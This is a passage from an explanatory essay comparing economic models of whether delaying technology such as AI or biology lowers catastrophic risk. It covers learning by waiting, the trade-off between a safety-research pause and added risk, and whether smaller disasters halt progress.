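Clancy also describes a case in which acceleration would be a serious mistake. AI companies might be on the way to developing a defence against engineered diseases, and they work mostly outside the universities that a science funder can influence. Faster biology would then bring the weapons forward but not the defence, as in the fourth row of the table before last. He considers the opposite case as well, in which science eventually ends the time of perils, so it makes sense to get through it faster.

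### When waiting pays

The models so far treat the risk at each level of technology as known. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is beneficial or harmful. People can find out by using it more widely (learning by doing) or by letting time pass (learning by waiting). Wider use can't be reversed, so learning by doing may leave the world stuck with a harmful technology, but waiting postpones any benefits.

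Whether it is better to wait depends partly on how likely the technology is to be bad. Suppose a technology yields 10 units of benefit a year if it is good and 30 units of harm a year if it is bad, with a 20% chance that it is bad. Only two years matter, and everyone will know the truth after the first. Using it fully in both years is worth 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), or 4 units on average. Waiting a year and then using it only if it is good is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 units on average. If the chance that it is bad were 5%, using it in both years would be worth 16 units and waiting only 9.5.

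Waiting loses its advantage if people learn nothing during the year, because it is then worth 2 units instead of 8. It is also the worse choice if people can stop using the technology after bad news, because starting at once and stopping if necessary is worth 10 units. Slow scaling is therefore better when the possible harm is large, mistakes are hard to undo, and people would learn things by waiting that they would not learn from early use on a small scale.

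A company that would profit from success and escape part of the harm will want to go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who doesn't know exactly what the company will learn can do no better, in the worst case, than to cap the scale of use and loosen or tighten the cap as evidence arrives. The company may still go more slowly than the cap allows if it has worrying private information, and in their model this caution never leaves society worse off. Under their assumptions, of the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would always have reason to keep enforcing. The result assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap on everyone, which becomes doubtful once many actors can make the technology.

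A delay can also be useful because it gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a harmful technology become harmless at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already widely used. The value of a delay then depends on how quickly the safety work succeeds.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works this out for a company developing AI. A pause adds state risk without reducing transition risk, so it raises total risk unless safety research lowers the later risk by more than the pause adds. In Gan's main scenario, a month's pause at the start adds only about 0.002 to the accumulated hazard, because early systems are not very dangerous. The later hazard at that point is 1.39, and a month of safety research removes 8.3% of it, or about 0.11. Just before the end, a pause adds more hazard than the research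 removes, because the system in use is very dangerous and there is hardly any later hazard left to reduce.

In this scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the company first spends a year on safety research alone and then develops AI along the original path, the risk is 8%, even when research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Part of the gain comes from computing power quadrupling each year, which lets a company that starts a year late repeat the original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety.

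The model's inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to those judgments, and nobody has measured that productivity. Gan finds that if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could keep the risk under a fairly strict monthly limit without delaying development by more than a year. The model also leaves out rivals, who might use the delay to catch up.

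### Whether a smaller catastrophe would stop the growth

Shovelain and Turchin suggest that a smaller catastrophe might stop technological progress before anyone can cause extinction. Smaller catastrophes are more likely than larger ones, by a factor of two to three in an estimate they cite, so one will probably come first.

That ratio isn't very reassuring. If both kinds of catastrophe become more likely at the same pace, the larger kind still comes first in a quarter to a third of cases. Smaller catastrophes would have to be 99 times as likely as larger ones to bring that down to 1%.

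A smaller catastrophe that stops progress can also leave a high risk of an existential one. In the worked example without countermeasures, if smaller catastrophes are twice as likely as existential ones, there is an even chance that a catastrophe of either kind will have happened by about year 24. By then N, the number of actors able to use the technology, is about 8,000, and the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 8%. If a smaller catastrophe stopped N from growing but nobody lost the ability to use the technology, the risk of existential catastrophe over the next ten years would be 55%. To remove most of that risk, the smaller catastrophe would have to take the technology away from most of those who already had it. If smaller catastrophes were 100 times as likely as existential ones, the first would probably come by year 14, when N is only about 240. The remaining risk would then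 be about 0.24% a year, which leaves far more time to act.

Shovelain and Turchin note that the mechanism fails if the number of actors grows very quickly, because many smaller catastrophes could then happen at once and add up to a global one. The time people need to react matters too. If it takes two years to agree on a halt, N doubles in that time if its doubling time is two years, and grows sixteenfold if it is six months.

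There is little historical evidence that disaster stops a technology. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to begin an all-out bomb program. A disaster could also stop research that defenders need. A disaster from which civilization never recovered would itself be an existential catastrophe. Whether civilization recovers therefore affects total risk, although Shovelain and Turchin say it doesn't matter for their argument. Survivors who rebuilt would eventually face the same dangerous technologies again, as in the imagined return to 1924.

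### Which assumptions decide whether delay helps

Most of the disagreement about delay comes from a few assumptions that the models make before any calculation begins.

| Assumption | Effect on total risk | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Risk depends on the level of technology, and protection advances in step with danger | Faster progress lowers it | Trammell and Aschenbrenner, main state-risk model |
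| Protection advances on its own schedule | Slowing the dangerous technology lowers it | Trammell and Aschenbrenner, counterexample; Clancy, case of AI defences |
| Each new step carries a fixed risk | Speed makes no difference, but stopping early lowers it | Russian roulette model |
| Society balances safety against consumption well | Faster growth lowers it further | Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Kuznets curve |
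| Rivals race and ignore the shared risk | Faster growth may not lower it | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* |
| Time brings warnings or better safety methods, and mistakes are permanent | Going slowly at first lowers it | Koh and Sanguanmoo; Gan |

Some of these conflicts are smaller than they look. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object mainly to slowing all technology, and they accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that helps people engineer pathogens may do more good than any change in overall speed. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high, so growth could be too fast as well as too slow. Gan wants a delay only while it is improving safety, and in his scenario development then returns to its original speed.

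A selective delay requires people to tell dangerous work from protective work and keep the two apart. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted in 1955 that this was possible. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that any attempt to do so would probably fail within a decade. Clancy answers that even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. The worked example supports Clancy's point, provided that defences improve faster than the technology spreads. A five-year head start cuts the total risk from 2.1% to 0.4% if defences would otherwise begin in year 15, and a ten-year head start cuts it from 11% to 0.4% if they would otherwise begin in year 20.
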